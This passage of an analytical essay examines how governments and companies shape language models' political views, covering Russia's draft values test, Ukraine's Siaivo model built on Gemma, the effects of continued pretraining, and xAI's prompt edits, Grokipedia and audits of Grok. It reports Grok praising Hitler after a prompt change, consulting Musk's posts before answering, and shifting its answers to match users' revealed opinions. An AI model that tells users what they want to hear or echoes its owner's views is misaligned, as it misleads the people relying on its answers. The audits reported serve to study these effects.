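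*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), a companion study from Ghent, compared how models described prominent people and concluded that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. Comparing finished models can't show whether that worldview came from the corpus or from post-training. For GigaChat, post-training seems the more likely source because so much of the corpus is English.

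### The planned test of values

On November 27, 2026, the digital ministry published draft rules for checking whether a model complies with Russian law and traditional values. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer tests the model and sends the results to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming in Moscow, along with a description of the model's algorithms, components and training. The developer also gives the institute unlimited access to the model, so that testers can ask it any number of questions on any topic. A government commission then decides on the model's status.

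In August, officials and companies agreed that several independent laboratories could do the testing, according to CNews's *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The November draft names only the one institute.

The independent channel TV Rain, which found the draft, gives more detail in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). The institute would compare a model's answers with reference data, partly by using other language models as graders. In practice, the people who write the reference answers would decide what "traditional values" means, which is what the European businesses objected to.

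The draft also says the test questions should be changed and published no more than once a year. A developer could therefore download the questions and post-train the model on suitable answers, without changing how it describes the same matters elsewhere. China's standard calls for new test questions every month and also limits how much unwanted text may remain in a corpus. As Kommersant and TV Rain describe the Russian draft, the institute would judge only the model's answers.

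The computing requirement is a more serious obstacle for a small company. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the open GigaChat, which processed 9.5 trillion tokens, needed about

6 · 3.3 × 10⁹ · 9.5 × 10¹² ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations

A cluster that achieved 40% of one exaflop would finish this in under six days. A model with 30 times as many active parameters would take over five months on the same cluster, and about six weeks on one that met the sovereign minimum. Starting from an existing model saves nearly all of that time, which is one reason Russian developers wanted to keep foreign components legal.

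The ministry wants the rules to take effect on March 1, 2027. A model needs a positive assessment for either status, so none can have qualified under the rules by December 2026.

Some officials want to go further than a test. On December 3 the business newspaper Vedomosti reported on a speech by Boris Rapoport, a deputy department head in the presidential administration, under the headline *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать* (2026) ("The state must build into AI the ideology it wants to promote"). According to UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Official Says Russian AI Must Carry State Ideology*, he argued that 78% of Russians use AI and 53% of those users rely on foreign models, which comes to about 41% of all Russians. He also pointed to DeepSeek, which in his words "does not hide" that users can't speak badly of China's Communist Party.

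DeepSeek is an awkward example for Russia because Russian companies build some of their services on it, and so start from a model whose developer had to satisfy another government. Rapoport was speaking to political consultants, and neither the law nor the November draft, as reported, requires developers to train a model on state ideology.

### Siaivo

Ukraine's digital ministry and Kyivstar, a mobile operator, agreed in June 2025 to develop a Ukrainian language model. Kyivstar builds the model and pays for it, while the ministry coordinates the experts, the collection of text and the ethical rules. Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026) explains that the plan was always to adapt an existing model. In December 2025 the ministry announced the choice of Google's Gemma.

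The political aim of Ukraine's model was clear from the start. The Ministry of Digital Transformation headlined a June 2025 interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister, "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". The ministry's *Siaivo* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 136,000 people voted in the state's Diia app on a name for the model and chose Siaivo, meaning "radiance".

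The project has repeatedly missed its dates.

| Date of announcement | What officials or developers expected |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version by December 2025 |
| March 2026 | Public test in late spring 2026 |
| Mid-2026 | Development complete by mid-November 2026 |
| August 2026 | Test version by the end of December, public access in January 2027 |

The current minister, Oksana Ferchuk, gave the latest dates in Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. Part of the delay comes from training a small model first. Andrii Zhelezniak of Kyivstar said in June that the team was finishing a four-billion-parameter pilot, which it was using to practise training, testing and evaluation before paying for a larger model. By mid-June a version was in closed testing, according to Glavcom's *Україна отримає закон про ШІ і власну мовну модель* (2026).

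Siaivo has no published results yet, so nobody outside the project can say whether it correctly identifies which country Crimea belongs to, or whether its descriptions of the war differ from those of the Gemma model it is built on.

Reports disagree about which version of Gemma Siaivo is built on. InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) names Gemma 3, while Ekonomichna Pravda names Gemma 4. The pilot and the larger model may have different bases. The version matters because each has its own training text and post-training, and Siaivo will inherit the effects of both.

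Language skill alone is also becoming a weaker reason to adapt a model. In August the ministry launched a ranking of models by their Ukrainian, according to InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). It covers translation, reading, school examinations and following instructions. An unadapted Gemma 4 was among the leaders, along with MamayLM and Lapa, which developers had adapted for Ukrainian. MamayLM is built on the older Gemma 3, so Google's general improvements can apparently raise a model's Ukrainian as much as adapting the previous generation did. The ranking doesn't measure viewpoint, which remains a main argument for a national model but has the least evidence behind it.

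### Ukrainian text from archives and ministries

The team is collecting text from about 90 state bodies, research institutions, media outlets and universities. The state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes of historical documents, official acts and scholarly works. Much of this must be scanned images, so it probably contains less text than its size suggests. If a scanned page takes up one megabyte and yields 1,000 tokens (invented but plausible figures), 10 terabytes would hold ten million pages, or 10 billion tokens. The Russian web text in GigaChat's corpus is more than a hundred times that estimate.

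Scans also contain errors. InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reports that in November the project was still looking for volunteers to compare the machine transcriptions with the original pages, correct them and restore missing lines. Such errors greatly reduced how much the models trained on old books gained from a given amount of computation.

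Imperial and Soviet officials wrote many of the documents in Ukraine's archives, often in Russian, and described Ukrainian national movements in the terms of the governments they served. A filter based on a list of domains or institutions would admit these documents as Ukrainian text. Developers could label each document with its date and origin during training, so that the model could learn to associate Soviet terms with Soviet documents.

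A committee of more than 70 specialists will judge the model's language, its treatment of culture and history, its ethics and legality, and its scientific and technical quality. Crimea should be easy for the committee, since Ukrainians broadly agree on the answer and most other governments recognize the peninsula as Ukrainian. The committee will find it harder to choose a single Ukrainian answer on subjects that Ukrainians disagree about, such as the nationalist movements of the Second World War.

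On November 11, 2026 the government issued a decree on a national corpus for training language models. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект заговорить українською* (2026), the ministry has three months from the decree's entry into force to create the corpus. Executive bodies must hand over anonymized data within a month of a request, while the decree only recommends that archives, libraries, schools and businesses help. The corpus is therefore due in February 2027 at the earliest, after the planned public release of Siaivo, so the model's first version may have to rely on data the team had already gathered.

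The decree denies access to anyone under sanctions and to anyone who does business in Russia, Belarus, or a country in a military or customs union with them. Read literally, this could exclude a global company with an office in Kazakhstan. Such companies make the base models that Ukraine builds on, and better Ukrainian text in their training data would reduce the need to adapt those models.

The restriction may also be hard to maintain, because the ministry plans to publish the base version of Siaivo and the project's Ukrainian datasets for anyone to use. If those datasets overlap with the national corpus, Russian developers will be able to download part of that corpus.

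### What continued pretraining overwrites

Russia and Ukraine both rely on continued pretraining to adapt foreign models. This approach can go wrong. Academia Sinica's withdrawn chatbot, for example, may have inherited mainland Chinese answers from its base model as well as from its instruction data.

The training uses the same loss as before, but it begins with the probabilities of the finished model. It helps to group the new text by context, meaning the words that precede the next token. If context c occurs n_c times in the new text and is followed by token x with frequency p_c(x), and the model gives that token the probability q_c(x), the loss is

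L = −Σ_c n_c Σ_x p_c(x) log q_c(x)

Suppose the borrowed model uses term A for an event 70% of the time, while Ukrainian news reports use it 5% of the time. If the new corpus contains many such reports, training pushes the model towards 5% in that context. But a context that never occurs in the new text (n_c = 0) adds nothing to the loss. If the corpus has no English travel guides, training doesn't directly correct the term the model uses in them.

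Training may still change the model's behavior in other contexts, because the model uses the same internal numbers in many of them. The new term might carry over to travel guides, or the old one might persist. The training might also damage an unrelated skill, such as arithmetic, an effect researchers call forgetting.

Developers usually limit forgetting by mixing in some text like the original training data. This can also preserve the old framing. If a quarter of the mixture uses term A 70% of the time, and the model can't tell that text from the new text, the loss is lowest when

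q(A) = 0.25 · 0.70 + 0.75 · 0.05 ≈ 0.21

If the older text is in English and the new text is in Ukrainian, the model can tell them apart and learn to use A 5% of the time in Ukrainian while using it as often as before in English. A model can therefore pass every test in Ukrainian and still give a different account to someone who asks in another language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found across 112 languages that the balance between Russian and Ukrainian positions in commercial models already varies with the language of the prompt.

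T-lite is a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that a Russian company trained further for Russian. *GigaChat Family* compares T-lite and Qwen 2.5 with the open GigaChat, which was trained on Russian from scratch. Comparing T-lite with Qwen 2.5 gives some idea of how much a model learns and forgets during further training.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 (%) | T-lite (%) | Open GigaChat 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions in Russian | 37.3 | 58.3 | 68.8 |
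| Academic knowledge, in Russian | 63.2 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Academic knowledge, in English | 71.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 70.4 | 59.2 | 39.3 |
| Writing computer programs | 85.4 | 79.9 | 37.8 |
| Following instructions | 81.9 | 73.0 | 43.3 |

T-lite gained 21 points on the factual questions in Russian and kept its academic knowledge in English. It lost 11 points in mathematics and less in programming and following instructions. The open GigaChat scored even higher on Russian facts but far lower in the last three rows, which shows what a developer can gain by building on a foreign model. Sberbank's larger models score much higher on those tests, so training from scratch doesn't have to produce a weak model if the developer can afford enough of it. The three models also had different post-training, and the figures don't separate its effects from those of the earlier stages.

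None of these tests measures a framing. Research on persistence comes closer, but its results are mixed. Waight and colleagues shifted a Llama model's answers about China with a few thousand scripted articles, but Kocur's two modern Polish models often kept their modern spelling even after four passes over old newspaper text. A likely reason is that the Polish models had more to unlearn, since they had been trained on a large amount of text in modern spelling, whereas Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese. The measures also differ. Waight and colleagues recorded only which answer was more favourable, while Kocur recorded how often the modern spelling persisted.

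Gemma's position is probably closer to that of the Polish models, because Google trained it on many languages. If Gemma's undisclosed corpus resembles FineWeb2, which has thirteen Russian documents for every Ukrainian one, it contains far more text about Crimea in Russian than in Ukrainian. The two languages also share an alphabet and many tokens.

The most direct evidence on political views is Ito and Takaguchi's finding that some Chinese models still followed the Chinese government's line after Japanese companies had retrained them. The companies did not run a controlled experiment, so the finding doesn't show how much text would have changed this. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back knowledge that post-training had suppressed. So if Kyivstar corrects a framing only in post-training, a company that later adapts the published Siaivo could accidentally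 undo the correction.

Continued pretraining is therefore most likely to work where the new text is plentiful and resembles the situations in which people will use the model. It should teach Siaivo the names of Ukrainian institutions, current laws and the usual Ukrainian terms for the war. It is less reliable for teaching assumptions that Ukrainian authors seldom state, and for changing answers in other languages.

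Because Google publishes Gemma's weights, Kyivstar can measure this directly by giving the same prompts to the original Gemma, the model after continued pretraining, and the finished assistant. A direct question about Crimea would be the least informative, since a few post-training examples can determine the answer. The team would learn more from requests in Ukrainian, Russian and English that involve the peninsula only indirectly, such as a list of Russia's Black Sea ports or a travel itinerary for Yalta. If the original Gemma already leaves Sevastopol off the list of Russian ports, Siaivo's correct answer would not come from the new corpus.

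## Grok and the attempt to change a chatbot's politics

Elon Musk objected to the politics of Grok, a chatbot that his own company, xAI, trained, launched in 2023 and runs on his social network X. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) recounts that an early audit found Grok leaned to the left, and that xAI promised to make it more neutral. Unlike Ukraine, which has to work with a base model that Google trained, Musk controls his model's corpus, post-training and system prompt, so he can try to change its politics at any stage.

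### Complaints and prompt changes in 2025

The early interventions were small edits to the system prompt. In February 2025 an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. In May another edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

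In June Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On June 21 he announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain it on the result. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) quotes his reason, that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, and their suggestions included Holocaust denial.

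Musk was describing framing transfer from newspapers. Retraining a model takes months, but a new system prompt works immediately. By July 6 the prompt included an instruction to give "politically incorrect" answers. Within days Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and withdrew the instruction. On July 11 it told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives this chronology.

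The training data may help explain why such a mild instruction had such an extreme effect. People who say online that they are about to be politically incorrect often then say something racist. The prompt probably made the model more likely to produce that kind of text, as well as the blunt conservatism xAI presumably wanted.

Search results also influenced some answers that month. When a user asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it looked up Musk's posts on X before replying. AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, found that Grok did this only for certain questions.

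### The New York Times test

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Reporters used xAI's interface for programmers and added the system prompts the company had used on different dates. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* passage that FlowingData quotes.

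The totals are weak evidence of a general move to the right. If 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about one time in four. The totals also ignore how far each answer moved. The pattern by subject is more informative, because random variation would be unlikely to separate economic questions from social ones.

The *Times* also tested a version sold to businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so the public chatbot's slant came largely from the prompt. An instruction to distrust the media doesn't mention abortion, so the model had to infer how it applied to that topic. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the *Times* that Grok is "not that easy to control", according to eWeek's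 *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, reports a similar result from two political quizzes. It compares seven chatbots with earlier results for the same kinds of model. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, a quiz with 62 statements, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center.

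Two chatbots from conservative social networks show the effects of other methods. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity and cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, but it still scored as liberal on the Political Compass. Gab's Arya, which its developers had apparently post-trained to be conservative, scored at the far right of the Pew scale. But Arya gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it often scrambled the words, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Post-training changed the politics far more than the choice of sources did, although Gab's post-training seems to have damaged the model. Quizzes are a crude measure, as Brookings acknowledges, because few people ask a chatbot to fill one in.

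### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, used longer conversations. In July 2026, scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six AI systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Each user first revealed a randomly assigned opinion over several turns, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 10 and recorded whether the system had taken a position. On the abortion scale, 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal.

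Grok 4.3 declined to take a position on abortion in 85% of its answers, but it always took one on climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its climate answers averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed no opinion and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Four of the other systems stayed within two tenths of a point for every kind of user.

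Timoneda had run the same abortion script on the older Grok 3 in February 2026, which allows a comparison. The table's averages exclude refusals, except in the last row.

| Users' revealed view | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 9.2 (strongly liberal users) | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (only two answers) | 0.8 |
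| Everyone, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 gave both liberals and conservatives roughly the answers they wanted. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but not for liberals, so the shift to the right came from its answers to liberals. It also answered conservatives more readily than Grok 3 did. An audit that scored refusals as neutral would have found hardly any change.

The comparison covers one topic, many of its averages are based on few answers, and a single language model scored both versions. Timoneda had not registered the February test in advance, and nobody can repeat it because xAI has withdrawn Grok 3. Timoneda also stresses that the data show a change but not its cause, which may have been a deliberate decision or a side effect of other training decisions. Both tests used the programmers' interface, where the *Times* had found Grok running without its public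 instructions, so the change is probably in the model itself. It more likely came from post-training than from the corpus, because post-training costs much less to redo for each release.

Other systems also had leanings. When given no information about the user, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 on abortion, on the liberal side of the range that Timoneda defined as neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on 35% of questions from strongly conservative users, but on hardly any from other users.

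### Political text in English corpora

If Musk's diagnosis is right, the political leaning of English-trained models should be visible in their training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for it in three open models whose training data share almost no text. They randomly sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one breaking ties.

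| Training data | Model and stage | Left (%) | Right (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

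Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, but the ratios are approximate. About 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 are neutral, so if the classifier mislabeled 1% of those as left- or right-leaning, they would make up about a sixth of the documents it flagged. If those errors were split equally between left and right, the true ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.77. In a test on American news, the classifier missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones, which also suggests that the real imbalance is larger. Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance by counting articles from news outlets with a known leaning, and again found more from the left in the three corpora where they could do this.

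The two sides also write about partly different things. Left-leaning documents more often dealt with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity, gun laws and policing. A model could therefore absorb a left-wing view of housing and a right-wing view of taxes from the same corpus. To allow for this, the researchers measured the corpus's stance on eight policy issues separately:

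stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

S is the number of documents that support a policy, and O is the number that oppose it. If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.6.

They then measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries, such as whether childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings. Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training data, at 0.88 on average. Both the models and the data favoured environmental protection and a liberal society, for example, and had only a weak stance on law and order.

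This is less conclusive than it looks. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the pretraining corpora are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Models learning their politics from their corpora would produce this result, but so would anything else that pushed all the models in the same direction. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

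The count by Ceron and colleagues also doesn't explain why the web leans left. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, and says the two together supply the largest share of training data. That claim is hard to reconcile with the open corpora, which consist mainly of ordinary web pages. An uneven count doesn't prove that the corpus is wrong either, because a page that supports environmental protection counts as left-leaning even if it mostly reports measurements. Ceron and colleagues don't argue that developers should balance the two sides.

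### Post-training and imitation

Post-training is the main alternative explanation. In the usual method, which Timoneda describes, people rank several answers to the same question, and training then favours answers like the ones they preferred. The raters apply their own judgment and the developer's guidelines, which have to define a good answer to a political question. If most raters or guideline writers have similar politics, the model will move towards their views without anyone intending it.

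The table is consistent with this, since the example answers used for OLMo 3 have by far the most uneven ratio. But OLMo 3 already leaned the same way on the policy issues before it was trained on those answers. The correlation between its leanings and its training data rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after the example answers. The leaning therefore seems to begin in the corpus and become stronger and more consistent in post-training. The evidence for pretraining is weaker, because base models often fail to answer.

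A new model could also copy the political leaning of an older one, because developers increasingly use models to write the example answers and rank the alternatives used in training. A political filter might miss some of this, since a model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers that another model generated. Such copying would help explain why chatbots from rival companies agree so much.

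Chatbot text can't be the original source, though, because researchers assembled The Pile in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and it has the highest ratio of the four pretraining corpora. Pythia, the model trained on it, would be the best test of what a corpus does by itself, because it had no post-training and its training data contained no chatbot text. But it gave so many invalid answers that its correlation of 0.66 is not statistically significant. Unlike the other models, it also leaned slightly towards restricting migration.

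Musk was probably right that much of Grok's leaning came from its training data. The evidence doesn't support his narrower claim about the "legacy media", because Ceron and colleagues counted news together with blogs, campaign pages and everything else.

### What xAI says about its training data

Outsiders can't repeat the count for Grok. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on all 20 indicators of openness about training data. That month xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their datasets, arguing that these are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. A court refused to suspend it while the case continued, and xAI appealed. CAIDP, a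 group that supports the law, said in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in 2026.

The fullest account of Grok's training data is in a form the European Union requires. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, lists public web pages, social media posts, licensed material, users' conversations and text written by xAI's own models, and puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens. The company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, updated the form for Grok 4.6 on August 12. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) specifies that the posts come from X and that Grok 4.3 wrote some of the artificial text. The company used such text mainly where real examples were scarce, and for skills such as reasoning and coding.

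Neither version mentions a rewritten corpus. The term "synthetic data" could cover one, but the purposes stated for that data don't suggest it. Both versions name public internet content as the main source, so as far as the company's documents show, Grok still learns mostly from the kind of text that Musk called garbage.

In August 2026 Musk told employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, that Grok would also train on all of the company's information, including their work. 凤凰网's *马斯克确认准备使用员工数据训练Grok AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that they would be the AI's parents and that it would inherit their thoughts and beliefs. He did not specify which data he meant, but engineering documents seldom discuss abortion or taxes, so they seem unlikely to pass on political beliefs.

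### Rewriting a corpus with a model

At a conference in September 2025, Musk explained how the rewriting would work. Grok would read a page, such as a Wikipedia article, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and then write a corrected version. TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* presents this as a plan for cleaning Grok's training data that would also apply to books and websites.

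In principle, rewriting can do more than a filter. In the earlier example of 70 texts with term A and 30 with term B, a filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate left A in 21% of the remaining texts. A program that rewrote texts with the same error rates would change 63 of the 70 to B and wrongly change three of the 30 to A, so A's share would fall to 10% without losing any texts. Rewriting can also add a fact that the original omitted, which no filter can do.

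Rewriting a training corpus with a language model takes considerable computation. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter, a third of what training takes. Reading 10 trillion tokens and writing as many again would therefore take two thirds of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on that corpus. If the model also wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token of rewritten text, as Musk's description of heavy computation suggests, the rewriting would take four times as much computation as the training. Rumman Chowdhury, who worked at Twitter until Musk dismissed her, told Axios that changing the data would be "fairly expensive" but that she wouldn't be surprised if the company tried.

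A more basic difficulty is that the model doing the correcting learned what is true from the uncorrected corpus. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* makes this argument about the encyclopedia that Grok writes, and it applies to the whole plan. Without instructions, Grok would presumably keep most of the framings it had absorbed. If told to prefer others, it would follow those instructions as unevenly as it followed the prompts of July 2025, and its mistakes would become training data. The falsehoods that a model wrote into scientific papers for *Deep Ignorance* contradicted one another too much to teach anything, so a rewriting program would also have to be consistent across billions of documents.

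### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, is the nearest thing to a public trial of the plan. xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokepedia". It began with about 885,000 articles and passed a million within weeks. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to adapt its text. Prospect magazine describes Grokipedia as a fork, a separate version that uses Wikipedia's articles as a template, and compares it with Ruwiki, a pro-Russian fork.

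*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, July 2026) compared articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. Four language models rated each article from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor", and the study matched the ratings with experts' descriptions of the politicians' parties. The models judged 39% of the Grokipedia articles biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's articles were more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. They were less favorable to politicians from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's were slightly more favorable to them. Party ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

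Grok was one of the four judges, and it also rated Grokipedia as more biased, though only by a small margin. This makes it less likely that the judges' politics produced the result. But the judges differed greatly in strictness (DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude 25%), and the researchers did not check the models' ratings against human ratings.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians in November. A program estimated whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. On the signing of an Ohio abortion law, for example, Wikipedia reports the event, while Grokipedia introduces the governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". In a first comparison in February, 89% of the Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia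 than on Wikipedia, as did 53% of the Democrats', close to an even split.

The researchers explain the difference by the politicians' voting records in Congress, scored from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. If x is this score, the move to the right from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is on average

shift = 0.067 + 0.227x

The biography of a Republican at 0.5 moves right by 0.18, and that of a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by 0.05. The shift is zero at about −0.3, so a moderate Democrat's biography also moves slightly to the right. Koch and Posztos call this stretching the spectrum, and suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Biographies of Republicans whose races had attracted at least $100,000 from Musk's political fund showed no clear extra shift.

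The two audits agree about the right but partly disagree about the left. A model that wrote in supporters' voices should flatter socially liberal politicians, but Vlahos and colleagues found it less favourable to them. This may be because the program Koch and Posztos used can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. It might still rate a hostile article as left-wing if the article lists a senator's left-wing positions at length. The researchers also had no biographies by other language models for comparison, so the stretching may be common to such models and not a result of Musk's views.

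Both audits show that rewriting text with a model changes its framing on a large scale and did not produce the neutral text Musk promised. Grokipedia also lacks Wikipedia's main safeguard, which is revision by many people. Earlier research that Koch and Posztos cite found that Wikipedia articles tend to be less biased when more people have revised them, but Grokipedia has apparently not reviewed its users' edits since April 2026.

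Grokipedia's framings may spread even if few people read it. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its wording already reaches users through web search. It could also enter later corpora through crawlers or through chatbot answers that people post online. Vlahos and colleagues suggest that models could be trained on it, but nobody has measured how much of it is in a corpus. The total effect would probably be small, because even if a million articles were all as long as those on politicians (about 6,500 words), they would make up less than 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens. However, a long Grokipedia article could be much of the English text available about a little-known minister, and a developer who trusts encyclopedias might include it several times.

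### The federal order on "woke AI"

The US government has taken up the same complaint as Musk. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order covers only what the government buys, whereas China's controls on answers apply to public chatbots in general.

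Supporters of the order can point to Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis and American founders, probably because its developers had overcorrected for a lack of diversity in the training images. Brookings, which opposes the order, accepts that chatbots have leaned liberal and that this was sometimes deliberate. The imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found also supports the claim that chatbots lean this way. A government that uses chatbots to inform its staff and the public has good reason to want accurate answers that don't favour a party.

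Critics reply that the order is partisan. Its examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, all ideas associated with the left, and Brookings considers the order an attempt to impose conservative values in the name of neutrality. Brookings also argues that complete neutrality is impossible because even a moderate answer takes a position. That objection would apply to any standard, including those Brookings prefers, such as showing several reasonable views. The one-sided list is a stronger objection, because a company worried about losing contracts would know to err against ideas associated with the left.

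The order also does little about absorbed viewpoints. It forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's answers, but framing transfer is by definition unintentional. The order's wording fits the prompt that told Grok to be politically incorrect better than it fits a corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, without disclosing their training data.
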